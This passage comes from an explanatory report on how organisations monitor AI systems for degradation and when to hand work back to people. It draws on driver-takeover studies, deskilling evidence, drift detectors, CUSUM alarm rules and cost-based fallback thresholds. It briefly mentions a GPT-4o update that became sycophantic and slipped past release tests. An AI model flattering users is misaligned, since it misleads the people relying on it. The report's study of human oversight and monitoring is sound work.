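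The same review reports that in another experiment, 75 per cent of participants could not prevent the car from leaving its lane when the automation switched off without warning. Kotseruba and Tsotsos take this figure from *Effect on Mode Awareness When Changing from Conditionally to Partially Automated Driving* by Feldhütter, Härtwig and colleagues (2019), a simulator study with 45 valid participants that tested whether drivers lose track of their duties when a car changes from Level 3 to Level 2. Its abstract covers where the drivers looked and what they said in interviews, but does not mention lane departures. The figure also doesn't match the whole sample, since 34 of 45 people would be 76 per cent and 33 would be 73. It may be rounded or describe a subgroup, so it is safer to conclude only that most participants failed than to use 75 per cent as a failure rate.

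*From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) summarises three further studies of silent failures. Louw and colleagues (2019) made the lane-keeping fail and found that drivers who were busy with another task responded more slowly and strayed from their lane more often. Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues found that drivers braked later and took over less well after a silent failure than drivers who had been in manual control. Mole and colleagues (2020) modelled drivers' response times and found that they vary systematically with the person and the situation. An organisation that plans around one average response time will therefore misjudge how quickly many of its staff respond.

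Explicit takeover requests help. According to Kotseruba and Tsotsos, they turn the driver's attention to the road ahead and the mirrors, especially if the car combines signals, such as a sound and a vibrating seat. In test-track research, when the car alerted drivers before a danger came into view, they took over safely and then drove about as well as they did after a long stretch of manual driving. In cars that gave no such alert, requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel did not make them steer earlier or prevent crashes. The alerted drivers also had a more capable system and more time, so these results don't isolate the effect of the alert. A test that did would give two groups the same failure and warn only one of them.

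Vague warnings are less effective. Kotseruba and Tsotsos describe an experiment in which Lu and colleagues told drivers to watch for hazards but did not ask them to take over. The warning made the drivers more aware of the scene, but many still hit a pedestrian. An email asking the service centre clerks to "keep an eye on" the sorter is this kind of warning.

### Showing drivers what the car has detected

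Wang and colleagues tried to help drivers without using an alarm. They put 48 drivers in a motion simulator of a Level 2 car and projected information onto the view of the road. One group saw coloured boxes around every object the car detected, a second saw a green line marking the car's planned path, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. Half drove by day and half by night, which left six people in each combination.

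Each driver met six silent failures involving hazards such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car. The box around the pedestrian was missing or the green line ran straight through the hazard, so the driver had to notice the missing box or the conflict between the line and the road. Drivers counted as having taken over if they turned the wheel by more than 10 degrees or pressed the brake by more than a tenth of its travel.

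The drivers took over in time in about 85 per cent of the 218 events analysed, with an average of 1.1 seconds to spare. On the study's estimates, darkness cut the odds of a successful takeover (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by a factor of about 15. A hazard in plain view raised the odds about ninefold compared with one that was hidden at first.

None of the three displays had a significant direct effect on whether drivers took over, so the case for them is indirect. Drivers who had a display rated their own awareness of the situation higher, and drivers with higher ratings took over more often. But drivers gave these ratings after each event, and having just avoided a pedestrian may make someone feel more aware. Wang and colleagues list knowledge of the outcome as a limitation. Their discussion says self-rated awareness was higher in the dark, but their results show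 it was lower.

More worryingly, showing the planned path raised drivers' trust in the system by about 16 points, and showing the path together with the boxes raised it by about 21, with ratings ranging from 0 to 91. These drivers had just experienced the system's failures. A display that makes people more confident in a failing system, without clearly helping them to take over from it, could do harm. But the groups were small and the experiment could reliably detect only large effects, so it may have missed a modest benefit.

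No group received a takeover request, so the study does not show how much of the difficulty came from the lack of warning. The 85 per cent success rate is also probably higher than it would be in everyday use, because the drivers had practised on one silent failure and then met six more in a single drive. Somebody who uses a reliable system every day might not meet one for months.

### Reduced monitoring

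People take over late partly because they watch a reliable system less. Kotseruba and Tsotsos cite many studies in which drivers of partly automated cars looked away from the road and did other things. Tiredness adds to this. In one experiment, people driving by hand reported medium fatigue after 45 to 50 minutes, while half of those using automation reported it after 20 minutes.

Feldhütter and colleagues concluded from their test that drivers lost attention because of *overreliance*, which developed as they gained experience with a very reliable system, and not because they forgot they were supposed to be monitoring. If that is right, reminding drivers of their duties addresses the wrong problem, because they already know their job but expect from experience that nothing will happen if they neglect it.

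Drivers can keep monitoring the road while automation is driving. Kotseruba and Tsotsos report that drivers become less distracted when traffic or visibility gets worse. They also cite a meta-study in which drivers who were motivated or instructed to watch the traffic were more aware of it with automation than without, because they did not have to steer. But monitoring is not always enough, since many of the test-track participants failed to act even though they were already watching the road. The title of Victor and colleagues' paper attributes this to an "expectation mismatch", which suggests that drivers saw the problem and expected the car to deal with it.

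The clerks at the service centre had an advantage over these drivers because they had to read each letter to do their own work, so a misdirected letter was hard to miss. A manager who approves an AI system's recommendations without reading the cases behind them is much more like the Level 2 driver.

### An outdated picture of the situation

A person who notices a failure may still not know what is going on. *Situation awareness* means perceiving what is around you, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next. Someone who has left a task to a machine is *out of the loop* and must rebuild that awareness to act well. Drivers can grab the wheel within a few seconds, sometimes before they have understood the traffic. *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving* (2024), a study of 30 drivers on public roads, criticises earlier research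 for focusing on how fast people take over and paying little attention to where they look.

SWOV's *Situation awareness increases when drivers have more time to take over* (2018), by Vlakveld and colleagues at the Dutch institute for road safety research, found that drivers detected 47 per cent of hazards when they had six seconds to take over and 29 per cent when they had four. Kotseruba and Tsotsos's review gives different figures for this well-known comparison, with 49 per cent at six seconds and 29 per cent at three. The original gain of 18 percentage points for two extra seconds is steeper than the review's 20 points for three.

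In the simulator experiment, fifty participants played a computer game on a tablet while the car drove itself for about 45 minutes. The route contained eight latent hazards, places where a danger might be about to develop, and the car issued a takeover request before each one. An eye tracker recorded whether the driver looked at the hazard. Drivers looked at between two and three of the eight hazards on average when they had four seconds of warning, and at nearly four when they had six seconds. None of the hazards turned into an emergency, so the result concerns awareness and doesn't show how many drivers would have crashed. Drivers may also have looked at a hazard without noticing it.

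Other experiments have produced different estimates of how long drivers need. In a study by SWOV (2015), people watching interrupted videos of traffic spotted fewer latent hazards if the video resumed two seconds before the hazard, but not if it resumed four or six seconds before. According to Samuel, Borowsky and colleagues (2016), earlier research found that younger drivers busy with another task needed at least eight seconds to become as aware as drivers who had been in control all along. Their own study of middle-aged drivers found that experienced drivers reach that level of awareness sooner. Watching a video is easier than resuming control of a car, which may explain why four seconds were enough in one study and too few in another.

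More time also makes the takeover smoother. Gold and colleagues (2013) gave drivers either five or seven seconds before they would reach a stationary object, and those with less time braked and steered more abruptly. When a system fails silently, the time left depends on when the driver notices, and any seconds lost to inattention leave less time to understand the situation.

### Lost practice

The driving experiments last about an hour, and the participants can all drive. Over months or years, though, people may also lose the ability to do the job. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic version of this argument in "Ironies of automation" (1983). As Frimpong (2026) summarises it in *AI Debris*, people who no longer do the routine work may be poorly equipped to intervene when they have to. Automation takes over the everyday cases that operators would have practised on, leaving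 them the rare and difficult ones.

Frimpong extends the argument to AI systems that an organisation withdraws. The old ability may not come back, though managers often assume it will. Skilled staff may have left, nobody may remember the unwritten parts of the work, and those who remain may lack confidence in their own judgement. Frimpong's paper is conceptual, and he acknowledges that there is little evidence. One of his cases is a recruiting tool that Amazon built to score job applicants and later abandoned because it was biased against women. No independently verified account shows whether years of using the tool changed how the company's recruiters judged applicants.

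The closest evidence on AI comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and the *adenoma detection rate* is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) describes an observational study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) at several centres. The study compared examinations done without AI before and after doctors had spent several months routinely using AI in other examinations. The detection rate without AI fell significantly. Margondai and colleagues do not give the size of the fall, which a hospital would need to judge how serious the problem is.

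The comparison is well chosen because it measures the doctors on the task they would have to do if the AI system failed. But it cannot establish that the AI caused the fall in detection rates. Even if the doctors were as skilled as before, the rate would fall if later patients had fewer adenomas, if the doctors had become busier, or if the clinics had started to choose different patients for examination without AI. Comparable doctors who never used AI, followed over the same months, would help rule out changes that affected everyone. Randomly assigning which doctors get the AI would be a stronger test.

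Even a real effect could have two explanations. The doctors might have lost some of their skill at recognising adenomas, or they might have got used to a prompt and searched less carefully when none came. Doctors might correct that habit of attention within days once the AI was gone for good, but lost skill would take longer to rebuild. Researchers cannot tell the two apart from a detection rate alone, so they would need to follow the same doctors for some time after they stopped using AI.

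Margondai and colleagues cite evidence from other activities alongside the study. People who had relied more on satellite navigation had poorer spatial memory when they had to find their own way, in both a single comparison and a three-year follow-up. In a controlled experiment, people who wrote essays with a large language model remembered less of what they had written and still performed worse when they later wrote without help. London taxi drivers who navigate from memory develop a larger rear hippocampus, a brain region involved in navigation. This finding shows growth through practice, so it supports the idea of loss through disuse only indirectly.

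None of this replicates the colonoscopy result in another profession. Navigation and essay writing are not jobs with a fallback procedure, and the 2026 paper offers a theory but no new measurements. Margondai and colleagues concede that several findings come from preprints or correlational studies, and that the causation could run the other way. People with a poor sense of direction, for instance, have more reason to use navigation software. They call the pattern "convergent rather than conclusive", which seems fair.

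Skills that fade are also easier to regain than to learn for the first time. Margondai and colleagues accept this, citing more than a century of research on memory, but they see a danger in the time relearning takes. A pilot who needs two weeks of practice to fly well by hand has no time for it when the autopilot fails. This is the main argument for regular drills, which would let people relearn skills before they need them.

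### From seconds to weeks

An office or a hospital ward usually has more time than a driver. If the shift lead at the service centre takes over the sorting at noon, she can spend an hour reading letters before she moves one. The driving results on warning times therefore can't be converted into a number for her, since eight seconds, a long time on a motorway, makes no difference in a mailroom. Like a driver, though, she still has to understand the situation she is taking over. She has to find out that the city has introduced a heating allowance, which teams handle it and where six weeks of misdirected letters have gone.

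The larger difference is that drivers get better feedback. When a car leaves its lane, the driver can see within moments that something is wrong. A letter sent to the wrong team may not come back for three weeks, and a patient whom a sepsis model missed may deteriorate without anyone connecting this to the model. Having weeks to act is little help to people who don't know they need to. In Wang and colleagues' simulator, drivers did far worse with hazards that were hidden at first than with visible ones, and many errors in office work are never in plain view.

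Weak feedback can also change the share of errors that staff catch, which the service centre example held at 80 per cent. If the new errors are harder to spot, and the share falls to 60 per cent as the sorter's error rate rises from 5 to 15 per cent, the errors that reach the public rise from 1 to 6 per cent of all cases. That is twice as many as if staff still caught 80 per cent. The share could also rise, because people tend to look harder at a system they have stopped trusting. An organisation would have to measure it, for example by having someone recheck a sample of letters after the clerks have finished with them.

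Lost practice probably matters more in offices and hospitals than the driving research suggests. Wang and colleagues accepted only people who had driven at least 5,000 kilometres in the past year, so every participant was in practice. A service centre that has used a sorter for three years may employ clerks who have never sorted the mail by hand. Unlike a pilot, a centre that can spare a fortnight can retrain people while the letters wait or while a few experienced staff handle the urgent ones. Ward staff who have to recognise sepsis tonight must rely on whatever skill they have kept.

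## Which signals can serve as a trigger, and where should the threshold lie?

People take over better after a clear warning, so an organisation must decide what triggers one. It needs a signal that people can measure or report, and a threshold at which somebody must act.

Triggers fall into three types. An *AI-health trigger* depends on the state of the AI system and its data, a *safety trigger* on the state of whatever the system acts on, and a *human-judgement trigger* on a person's belief that something is wrong. For an AI system that adjusts the settings of a distillation column at a chemical plant, an AI-health trigger might be a failed sensor, or settings that swing back and forth after the system changes them. A safety trigger might be pressure nearing the level that starts the emergency shutdown. A human-judgement trigger might be an operator finding that the system's advice contradicts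 the gauges. If any of these occurs, the plant could limit the AI system to giving advice or switch it off. This arrangement is an untested proposal.

| Signal | Type | What it can detect | How late it comes | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input drift | AI health | A change in the cases that arrive | Hours to days | It reacts to harmless changes and misses cases where only the right answer has changed. |
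| Measured errors | AI health | A fall in correctness, whatever the cause | Days to years, depending on when the right answers are known | Staff who act on the output can change the outcome. |
| Test cases with known answers | AI health | A change in the model | At the next test run | The test set lacks the kinds of case that nobody thought of. |
| Corrections and overrides | AI health | Errors that users notice | The same day, if somebody counts them | The count falls when staff stop checking. |
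| Physical safety limits | Safety | Danger, whatever the cause | Shortly before harm | Readings stay normal while other safeguards compensate. |
| A person's concern | Human judgement | Trouble that nobody planned for | Minutes to never | Concerns are vague, often mistaken and easy to keep quiet about. |

### Input drift

Input drift is usually the fastest signal because nobody has to know the right answers. A monitor compares recent inputs with a reference set, such as the letters from the sorter's first month. In finance, the most common measure is the *population stability index* (PSI), which divides the values of an input into bins and compares how full each bin is:

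PSI = Σ (aᵢ − rᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / rᵢ)

Here, rᵢ is the share of reference cases in bin i, and aᵢ is the share of recent cases. PSI is zero when the two shares match in every bin. Many firms treat a value above 0.2 as a significant change, but *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) describes this threshold as a rule of thumb without known error rates.

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, tested that threshold on 30 simulated days in which nothing changed, so every alarm was false. PSI set off an alarm on all 30 days with 50 cases a day, on 29 days with 100 cases, and on an average of fewer than two days with 200. Chance can explain most of these alarms, because with ten bins, random variation alone gives an average PSI of about 9 divided by the number of cases, or 0.18 for 50 cases and 0.045 for 200. Singh's data had 14 inputs, so in a small batch at least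 one of them was very likely to pass 0.2. The service centre could use PSI on its 1,000 daily letters, but a team that receives 50 a day could not.

A detector with few false alarms may be insensitive. In the same experiments, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap between two distributions, gave a false alarm on less than one day in 30 and detected drift on up to 90 per cent of the days with drift. Another common method, maximum mean discrepancy, gave equally few false alarms but detected almost nothing. Singh concludes that stricter thresholds reduce false alarms but make detection somewhat less sensitive. That trade-off is familiar from statistics, but the detailed results don't demonstrate it, because they list the same number of false alarms for the standard and the stricter thresholds.

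Even a perfect drift detector would give only indirect evidence about correctness. *Interpretable Model Drift Detection* (2025) notes that some changes in the data do a model no significant harm. After a storm, for example, the service centre might get three times as many letters about street lights, all of which the sorter can handle. It is more dangerous when the right answer changes but the letters don't, as when the city moves responsibility for street lights to another team. Solozobov simulated both kinds of change with about 590,000 card transactions. A combination of indicators detected every change that affected the inputs, but none that affected only the relation between the inputs and fraud. No method that uses only inputs could have detected the latter, and fraudsters have good reason to make their transactions look ordinary.

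Measures of how the output reads can be misleading too. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested whether such measures would give early warning of falling accuracy in long dialogues with language models, and none of the tests succeeded. Accuracy dropped within the first 20 turns, but the replies remained coherent and became more alike. With GPT-4o-mini, a consistency score fell from 0.79 to 0.64, but only long after most of the accuracy had been lost. A monitor could also use the model's own confidence, but that raises separate problems.

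### Measured errors, test cases and corrections

The most direct signal is the error rate, but measuring it requires cases with known right answers, which engineers call *labelled* cases. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of monitoring methods, concludes that the need for labels makes error rates more suitable for periodic audits than for real-time monitoring. Solozobov calls the time between a decision and its label the *blind period*. It can last days or weeks for card fraud, until customers report charges they did not make, and years for some medical predictions.

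*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) shows how late labels can delay an alarm. It simulated a mental health classifier that processed 300 cases a day, with an alarm due when precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct, fell by more than 5 per cent. With immediate labels, the alarm came shortly after the decline began. With labels a week late, it came several steps later. With labels a month late, it never came, partly because the simulation covered only about 33 days. A longer run would probably have produced an alarm about a month late.

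Sometimes a hospital can monitor an earlier outcome than the one its model was built to predict. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, suggest that a hospital with a model of 30-day survival could check how well the model predicts five-day survival. The service centre has an easier problem, because a clerk can tell where a letter belongs as soon as they read it. It can get labels the same day if it pays someone to produce them, so the delay in getting labels depends on staff time.

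Measured errors become unreliable when people act on the predictions. Feng and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that warns of a dangerous drop in blood pressure. Staff give fluids, the drop does not happen, and the warning counts as a false alarm. The algorithm therefore seems to perform worse when staff respond better to its correct warnings. A hospital could get an unbiased figure by withholding the predictions for a random group of patients, but that raises an ethical problem.

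*Test cases with known answers* avoid both delay and interference. The centre could keep 200 old letters whose correct teams it knows and run them through the sorter every night. If the supplier changes the model, some letters will start going to the wrong team, and staff can see which. This also works for a rented model that the centre cannot inspect. But the letters would predate the heating allowance, so the sorter could pass every night while sending letters about the allowance to the wrong team. OpenAI had the same problem with its GPT-4o update because none of its release tests measured sycophancy. Staff would have to keep adding recent cases for the test to detect changes in the world as well as in the model.

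Corrections and overrides provide labels with little extra work because they come from people who already read the cases, but they depend on how carefully those people read. Suppose the sorter's error rate triples from 5 to 15 per cent, while the share of errors that tired clerks catch falls from 80 to 27 per cent. The clerks correct about 4 per cent of all letters both before and after, so the override rate does not change. A falling override rate can therefore mean either that the system has improved or that people have given up on checking it. Rechecking a small random sample would distinguish the two.

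### Safety limits

A physical safety limit can serve as a trigger even when nobody knows what has gone wrong with the AI system. If the pressure in a vessel is too high, it has to be brought down whether the cause is drift, a software bug or a stuck valve. The limit is also harder to dispute because it comes from physics and engineering.

A trigger based on a physical limit, such as maximum pressure, can come too late, because operators and automatic controls can keep the pressure normal for months while an AI system gives poor advice. *Assured autonomy* therefore recommends also watching earlier signals: the remaining margin to a limit, the number of times the system runs up against a constraint, and the rate of events that tend to precede near misses. Most office work has no equivalent of pressure, so an error such as a misrouted letter doesn't trigger a shutdown.

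### Telling a decline from chance

Error rates fluctuate, so a monitor must ignore ordinary variation. *Statistical process control*, developed for factories, distinguishes *common-cause variation*, the predictable scatter of a stable process, from *special-cause variation*, which signals that something has changed. A *control chart* plots a measurement over time with limits around its normal range, and a point outside the limits triggers an alarm. Feng and colleagues recommend these charts for hospital AI, though they note that very few studies have evaluated continuous monitoring on medical data.

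The simplest version, the Shewhart chart, judges each new observation or batch on its own. That wastes information, because five slightly bad days in a row are more worrying than one. The *cumulative sum* or CUSUM rule adds up the evidence. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, give it in this form:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + ℓ_t), starting from S_0 = 0, with an alarm when S_t ≥ h

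S_t is the score after case t, and h is the threshold. ℓ_t is a *log-likelihood ratio*, the logarithm of the ratio of the latest result's probability if the system is degraded to its probability if the system is normal. Results that are more likely under degradation raise the score, and results that are more likely under normal operation lower it. The score cannot go below zero, so a long run of good results cannot mask a later decline.

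Suppose the sorter normally gets 5 per cent of letters wrong, and the centre wants to detect a rise to 10 per cent. An error is twice as likely in the degraded state, so each one adds ln(0.10/0.05) = 0.693 to the score. A correct answer is slightly less likely, so each one adds ln(0.90/0.95) = −0.054. About 13 correct answers cancel one error. With h = 8, twelve errors in a row would set off the alarm from a score of zero.

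While the sorter is normal, the score tends to fall by 0.017 per case and so stays near zero. After the rate doubles, the average change is

0.10 × 0.693 − 0.90 × 0.054 = 0.0207

This figure is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how easily the two states can be told apart. At that pace, reaching 8 takes roughly 390 labelled cases (8 / 0.0207). Xie and colleagues show that when false alarms must be very rare, no rule can have a much shorter worst-case average delay. In normal operation, it takes at least e^8, or about 2,980, cases on average before a false alarm occurs.

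Detection time depends on how fast the centre can label letters. Detection takes about two days at 200 labelled letters a day and about nineteen days at 20, plus any delay in obtaining the labels. The sorter handles 1,000 letters a day, and the decline causes it to misdirect 50 more of them each day. About 100 extra letters would therefore be misdirected before the alarm at the higher labelling rate, and nearly 1,000 at the lower rate.

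The guarantee of 2,980 cases is very cautious. By a standard approximation, the real average between false alarms is nearly 200,000 cases, or more than two years at 200 cases a day. A centre that could accept a false alarm every 3,000 cases could set h at about 4 and detect the decline in roughly half the time. Each additional point of h adds only about 48 cases to the delay but multiplies the time between false alarms by about e, or 2.7, a factor that *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) also gives. An organisation with too many false alarms can therefore avoid most of them by accepting a slightly longer detection delay. It should test the setting in a simulation first, since these figures are approximations.

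The sorter's earlier rule required more than ten errors in a sample of 100 on two days in a row. At an error rate of 10 per cent, that rule would take about eight days on average to trigger, while CUSUM with h = 8 would take about four days with the same sample. Part of the difference arises because the two-day rule gives fewer false alarms, but matching its false-alarm rate would delay CUSUM by only a little over half a day. The two-day rule is still easier to explain to a shift lead, which is an advantage if she is the one who must act on it.

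CUSUM requires someone to choose the degraded rate. With the values above, the score rises on average only if the true error rate exceeds about 7.2 per cent. A sorter stuck at 7 per cent could run for a very long time without an alarm, while one at 15 per cent would set it off after about 140 cases. People used CUSUM in medicine before anyone applied it to AI, and they had to make the same choice. In *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, Sibanda and Sibanda (2007) set their chart to detect a 50 per cent rise in the odds that a newborn would have a low Apgar score, a quick rating of the baby's condition. For the sorter, that would be a rise from 5 to 7.3 per cent, and detecting it with h = 8 would take about 1,600 labelled letters.

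Small organisations are at a disadvantage here. Hubig, Lack and Mansmann (2020), in *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care*, stress that results depend strongly on how many cases a hospital has and how often things normally go wrong. The same chart can therefore work well at a large hospital but react too slowly at a small one.

More informative measurements can speed up detection. In Feng and colleagues' simulation of the blood pressure algorithm, a chart that used the size of each error, instead of a simple right or wrong, set off an alarm for a large change after five patients. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) compares the benefits of a better signal and a better alarm rule in detectors that look for the point where a language model starts making things up. At equal false-alarm rates, a better score for each token (a word or part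 of a word) made detection 12.9 tokens faster, and accumulating the scores with CUSUM made it another 4.5 tokens faster. An organisation with limited time should probably improve its signal before it refines its alarm rule.

The worked example also assumes that the change is sudden and the cases are independent. The sorter declined over six weeks, so the score would have started to climb only once the error rate passed 7.2 per cent. CUSUM is still a reasonable choice. According to *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*, CUSUM is better suited to small, gradual changes than methods that compare one window of time with another. The assumption of independence is harder to defend. If 40 letters about the same rent increase arrive on one morning and the sorter gets them all wrong, the score jumps, although the 40 errors are evidence of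 only one problem.

### When a fallback is worth its cost

CUSUM can show that the sorter has probably got worse, but not whether people should take over. An organisation should switch to the fallback when the expected extra loss from keeping the AI system exceeds the extra loss under the fallback plus the loss from switching. In both cases, "extra" means compared with normal service.

To turn this into a threshold, let *n* be the number of cases a day and *T* the number of days until someone repairs the AI system. Each error costs *L*. The degraded system has an error rate of *e*, and the fallback has an error rate of *f* and costs an additional *w* per case to run. Switching over and back costs *K*. Falling back is then worthwhile if

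*n* × *T* × *L* × *e* > *n* × *T* × (*L* × *f* + *w*) + *K*

Dividing both sides by *n* × *T* × *L* gives the error rate above which the organisation should switch:

*e* > *f* + *w*/*L* + *K*/(*n* × *T* × *L*)

The threshold depends on *f*, the quality of the fallback. Suppose a misdirected letter costs £20 in delay and extra work, sorting by hand costs an additional £1 per letter, switching costs £4,000, and the repair will take 20 days. With 1,000 letters a day, hand sorting adds 5 percentage points to the threshold and switching adds 1. A centre whose practised clerks misdirect 3 per cent of letters should switch once the sorter's error rate exceeds 9 per cent. If a second centre's clerks have not sorted mail in years and misdirect 10 per cent, its threshold is 16 per cent. At a sorter error rate of 15 per cent, the first centre should therefore switch to hand sorting and the second should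 keep using the sorter, though it would be wise to start training its clerks.

The threshold also changes with the stakes. For 200 letters a day about benefits, where each mistake costs £100, the same calculation gives a threshold of 5 per cent for practised clerks, so the centre might hand-sort those letters and leave the rest to the AI system. If an engineer can fix the sorter in two days, the threshold rises to 18 per cent because the cost of switching is spread over so few letters, and the centre does better to wait. If clerks already correct many of the sorter's errors, the centre should count only the errors they miss and add the cost of their time.

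An organisation rarely knows for certain that its system has degraded. Suppose the sorter's error rate is 5 per cent when it is working normally and 15 per cent when it has degraded. With a threshold of 9 per cent, switching is worthwhile once the probability of degradation exceeds (9 − 5) / (15 − 5), or 40 per cent. Waiting for certainty would do more harm than an occasional unnecessary fallback.

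The hardest number to find is often *L*, because technical measures don't translate directly into harm. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* (Guo, Pfohl and colleagues, 2022) makes this translation for a model that predicts sepsis in intensive care. The model was trained on patients from 2008 to 2010, and its AUC was 0.09 lower on patients from 2017 to 2019. Among 100 patients, of whom about 11 would develop sepsis, this meant one more missed case. A hospital can discuss a missed case more easily than a drop in AUC, but whether to switch the model off still depends on how many of those 11 patients the staff would recognise without it. The paper also tested training methods meant to make models resistant to changes over time, and overall these did no better than ordinary training.

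Simulated decisions support the idea that costs should determine the response. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitoring policy that could carry on, retrain the model, alert a person while carrying on, or go back to an earlier version. Each intervention carried a penalty, measured in prediction errors, and the policy was compared with six alternatives on 13 data streams. The researchers wrongly predicted that having more options would never be meaningfully worse. When the penalty for retraining was low, policies that retrained often did better. At higher penalties, the new policy beat three simpler ones on four streams, each time only within a limited range of penalties. The policy could not hand the work to people, so the experiment provides little evidence about the cost of a manual fallback. The results do suggest that an organisation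 shouldn't copy another's trigger without comparing their costs.

### A tolerance for correctness

The cost rule gives a threshold that engineers can defend, but senior managers usually have to decide how much harm the organisation will accept. Financial regulators in Britain already require firms to set an *impact tolerance*, the maximum disruption to an important service that a firm can tolerate. Firms tend to express it as a length of time without service. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) proposes that firms set a tolerance for correctness as well as downtime, and decide in advance when a degrading model counts as failed.

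Shelby's example is a model that scores credit applications while the firm gradually moves into a new group of customers. The scores fit the new customers less and less well, but the model answers every application on time, so it never exceeds a tolerance based on downtime. Under his proposal, the firm would monitor inputs, test the output against cases with known answers, and start a fallback when correctness fell below the agreed level. He illustrates the framework with invented firms and has not tested it on real ones.

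A tolerance for correctness needs a duration or a total as well as a rate. The service centre could decide that no episode of degradation should misdirect more than 500 letters beyond the normal number. An error rate of 10 per cent would add 50 a day and use up this allowance in ten days. With 200 labelled letters a day, CUSUM would raise the alarm on about the second day, leaving a week to organise the fallback. With 20 a day, it would raise the alarm on about the nineteenth day, about nine days after the allowance ran out. In that case, the centre would have to label more letters, accept more false alarms or admit that it can't keep to its tolerance. Setting the limit is useful partly because it exposes this problem before the system degrades.

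Managers must also keep the baseline from drifting. If the centre resets "normal" each quarter to the previous quarter's average, a slow decline becomes part of the baseline and never sets off an alarm. The airline in Dekker's account stretched its lubrication intervals in much the same way. The centre can avoid this by keeping the launch error rate as its reference and changing it only through an explicit, recorded decision.

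Shelby acknowledges that correctness is much harder to monitor when a firm rents a model whose workings it can't see and whose version may change without notice. The firm can still use test cases and labelled samples of the model's output, but it lacks advance warning of a change and the means to find its cause. It may therefore have to fall back without knowing what went wrong.

### Declines that nobody foresaw

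A serious objection to fixed triggers is that they can miss kinds of decline nobody expected. Adding more measures helps only with failures someone can imagine, and each added measure brings more false alarms.

Human judgement can serve as a trigger alongside the fixed ones. The rule might require the shift lead to act whenever a clerk reports that the sorter seems wrong, even if every chart looks normal. OpenAI was free to set aside its testers' unease about GPT-4o, but a formal trigger would at least have required it to respond.

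False alarms are the main risk. Suppose the sorter is degraded on 2 per cent of working days, and clerks raise a concern on half of those days and, mistakenly, on 3 per cent of normal days. In a year of 250 working days, they would raise about ten concerns, of which seven or eight would be false. The probability of degradation after a single concern is therefore about 25 per cent, below the 40 per cent at which switching is worthwhile. If every concern led to a full fallback costing £4,000, the centre would waste about £30,000 a year on false alarms. Clerks might also stop reporting concerns after causing several needless fallbacks.

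The centre can avoid most of this loss if a concern first triggers a check. The shift lead spends an hour reading 100 raw outputs, and if ten or more are wrong, the probability of degradation rises above 90 per cent and she starts the fallback. Checks that find nothing would take seven or eight hours a year, which is worthwhile for a chance to catch a decline that no chart was designed to detect. A second clerk's concern is also strong evidence if the two reached it separately, but it adds much less if they had discussed it.

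This kind of check works only if the shift lead can recognise an error by reading the case, which she can do with a letter but not with a single sepsis score. When she can't see the problem in an individual output, she has to wait for outcomes or consult someone who understands the model. Meanwhile, the organisation could tighten its control without a full fallback. *Assured autonomy* proposes graded responses, in which a first breach narrows what the AI system may do, a persistent breach returns it to a more conservative policy, and a sustained high-risk state requires a person to authorise each commitment.

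At the chemical plant, the order should be reversed. The operator should be able to take control from the AI system on an unproven concern and investigate afterwards, because an explosion would do so much more harm than an hour of cautious operation that even a small probability of degradation justifies the takeover. This holds only if the manual fallback is safe. A crew that has not run the column by hand for three years may create a new danger by taking over on a hunch.

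A person may start a fallback even when the measurements look normal, but should not be able to cancel one that a fixed trigger has started just because the system seems fine to them. Otherwise a busy manager could dismiss any inconvenient alarm, and the organisation would again rely on an informal understanding of when performance is bad enough to act. If a fixed trigger keeps firing for no good reason, it needs a new threshold, which the centre can choose when no alarm is active, using the record of past alarms.

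## Can the AI system itself report that it is degrading?

The signals described so far come from people or instruments that observe the AI system from outside. A warning from the system itself would be faster and take less work, since nobody would have to label letters or watch a chart. Engineers have long built models that hand over the cases they are likely to get wrong, and a language model can also describe how its work went. Both self-reports can help with a single case or task, but they can stay the same while the system as a whole gets worse.

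### Answering only above a confidence level

In *selective prediction*, a model answers a case only if its confidence is above a set level. Otherwise it abstains, and a person takes the case. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) defines the two quantities that matter:

*coverage* = P(g(x) = 1)

*selective risk* = E[ℓ(f(x), y) | g(x) = 1]

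Here, f(x) is the model's answer to case x, y is the right answer, and ℓ is the loss when they differ. The selector g(x) equals 1 when the model answers and 0 when it abstains. Coverage is the share of cases the model answers, and selective risk is its average loss on those cases. The designer sets the highest acceptable risk and looks for the confidence level that gives the most coverage without exceeding that risk.

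A stricter level lowers the risk but leaves more work for people. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) cites an experiment by Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) in which an image classifier answered only 60 per cent of cases. The right label was missing from its five best guesses in 2 per cent of the cases it answered.

Chow showed in 1970 that the costs of an error and of an abstention determine the best confidence threshold. At the service centre, a misdirected letter costs £20 and sorting one by hand costs £1. If clerks never made mistakes, the sorter should keep a letter only when (1 − p) × £20 is less than £1, where p is the probability that its answer is right, so p must be above 95 per cent. Clerks who misdirect 3 per cent of letters add an average of 60p to each handover, which lowers the threshold to 92 per cent.

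### Learning which cases a person does better

Clerks sort some kinds of letter better than others, which a single confidence level ignores. In *learning to defer*, a rule called the *rejector* learns from past cases which ones to pass to a person. *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (2022) describes how the model and the rejector together minimise a combined loss. If every error counts equally, this is the error rate of the whole team:

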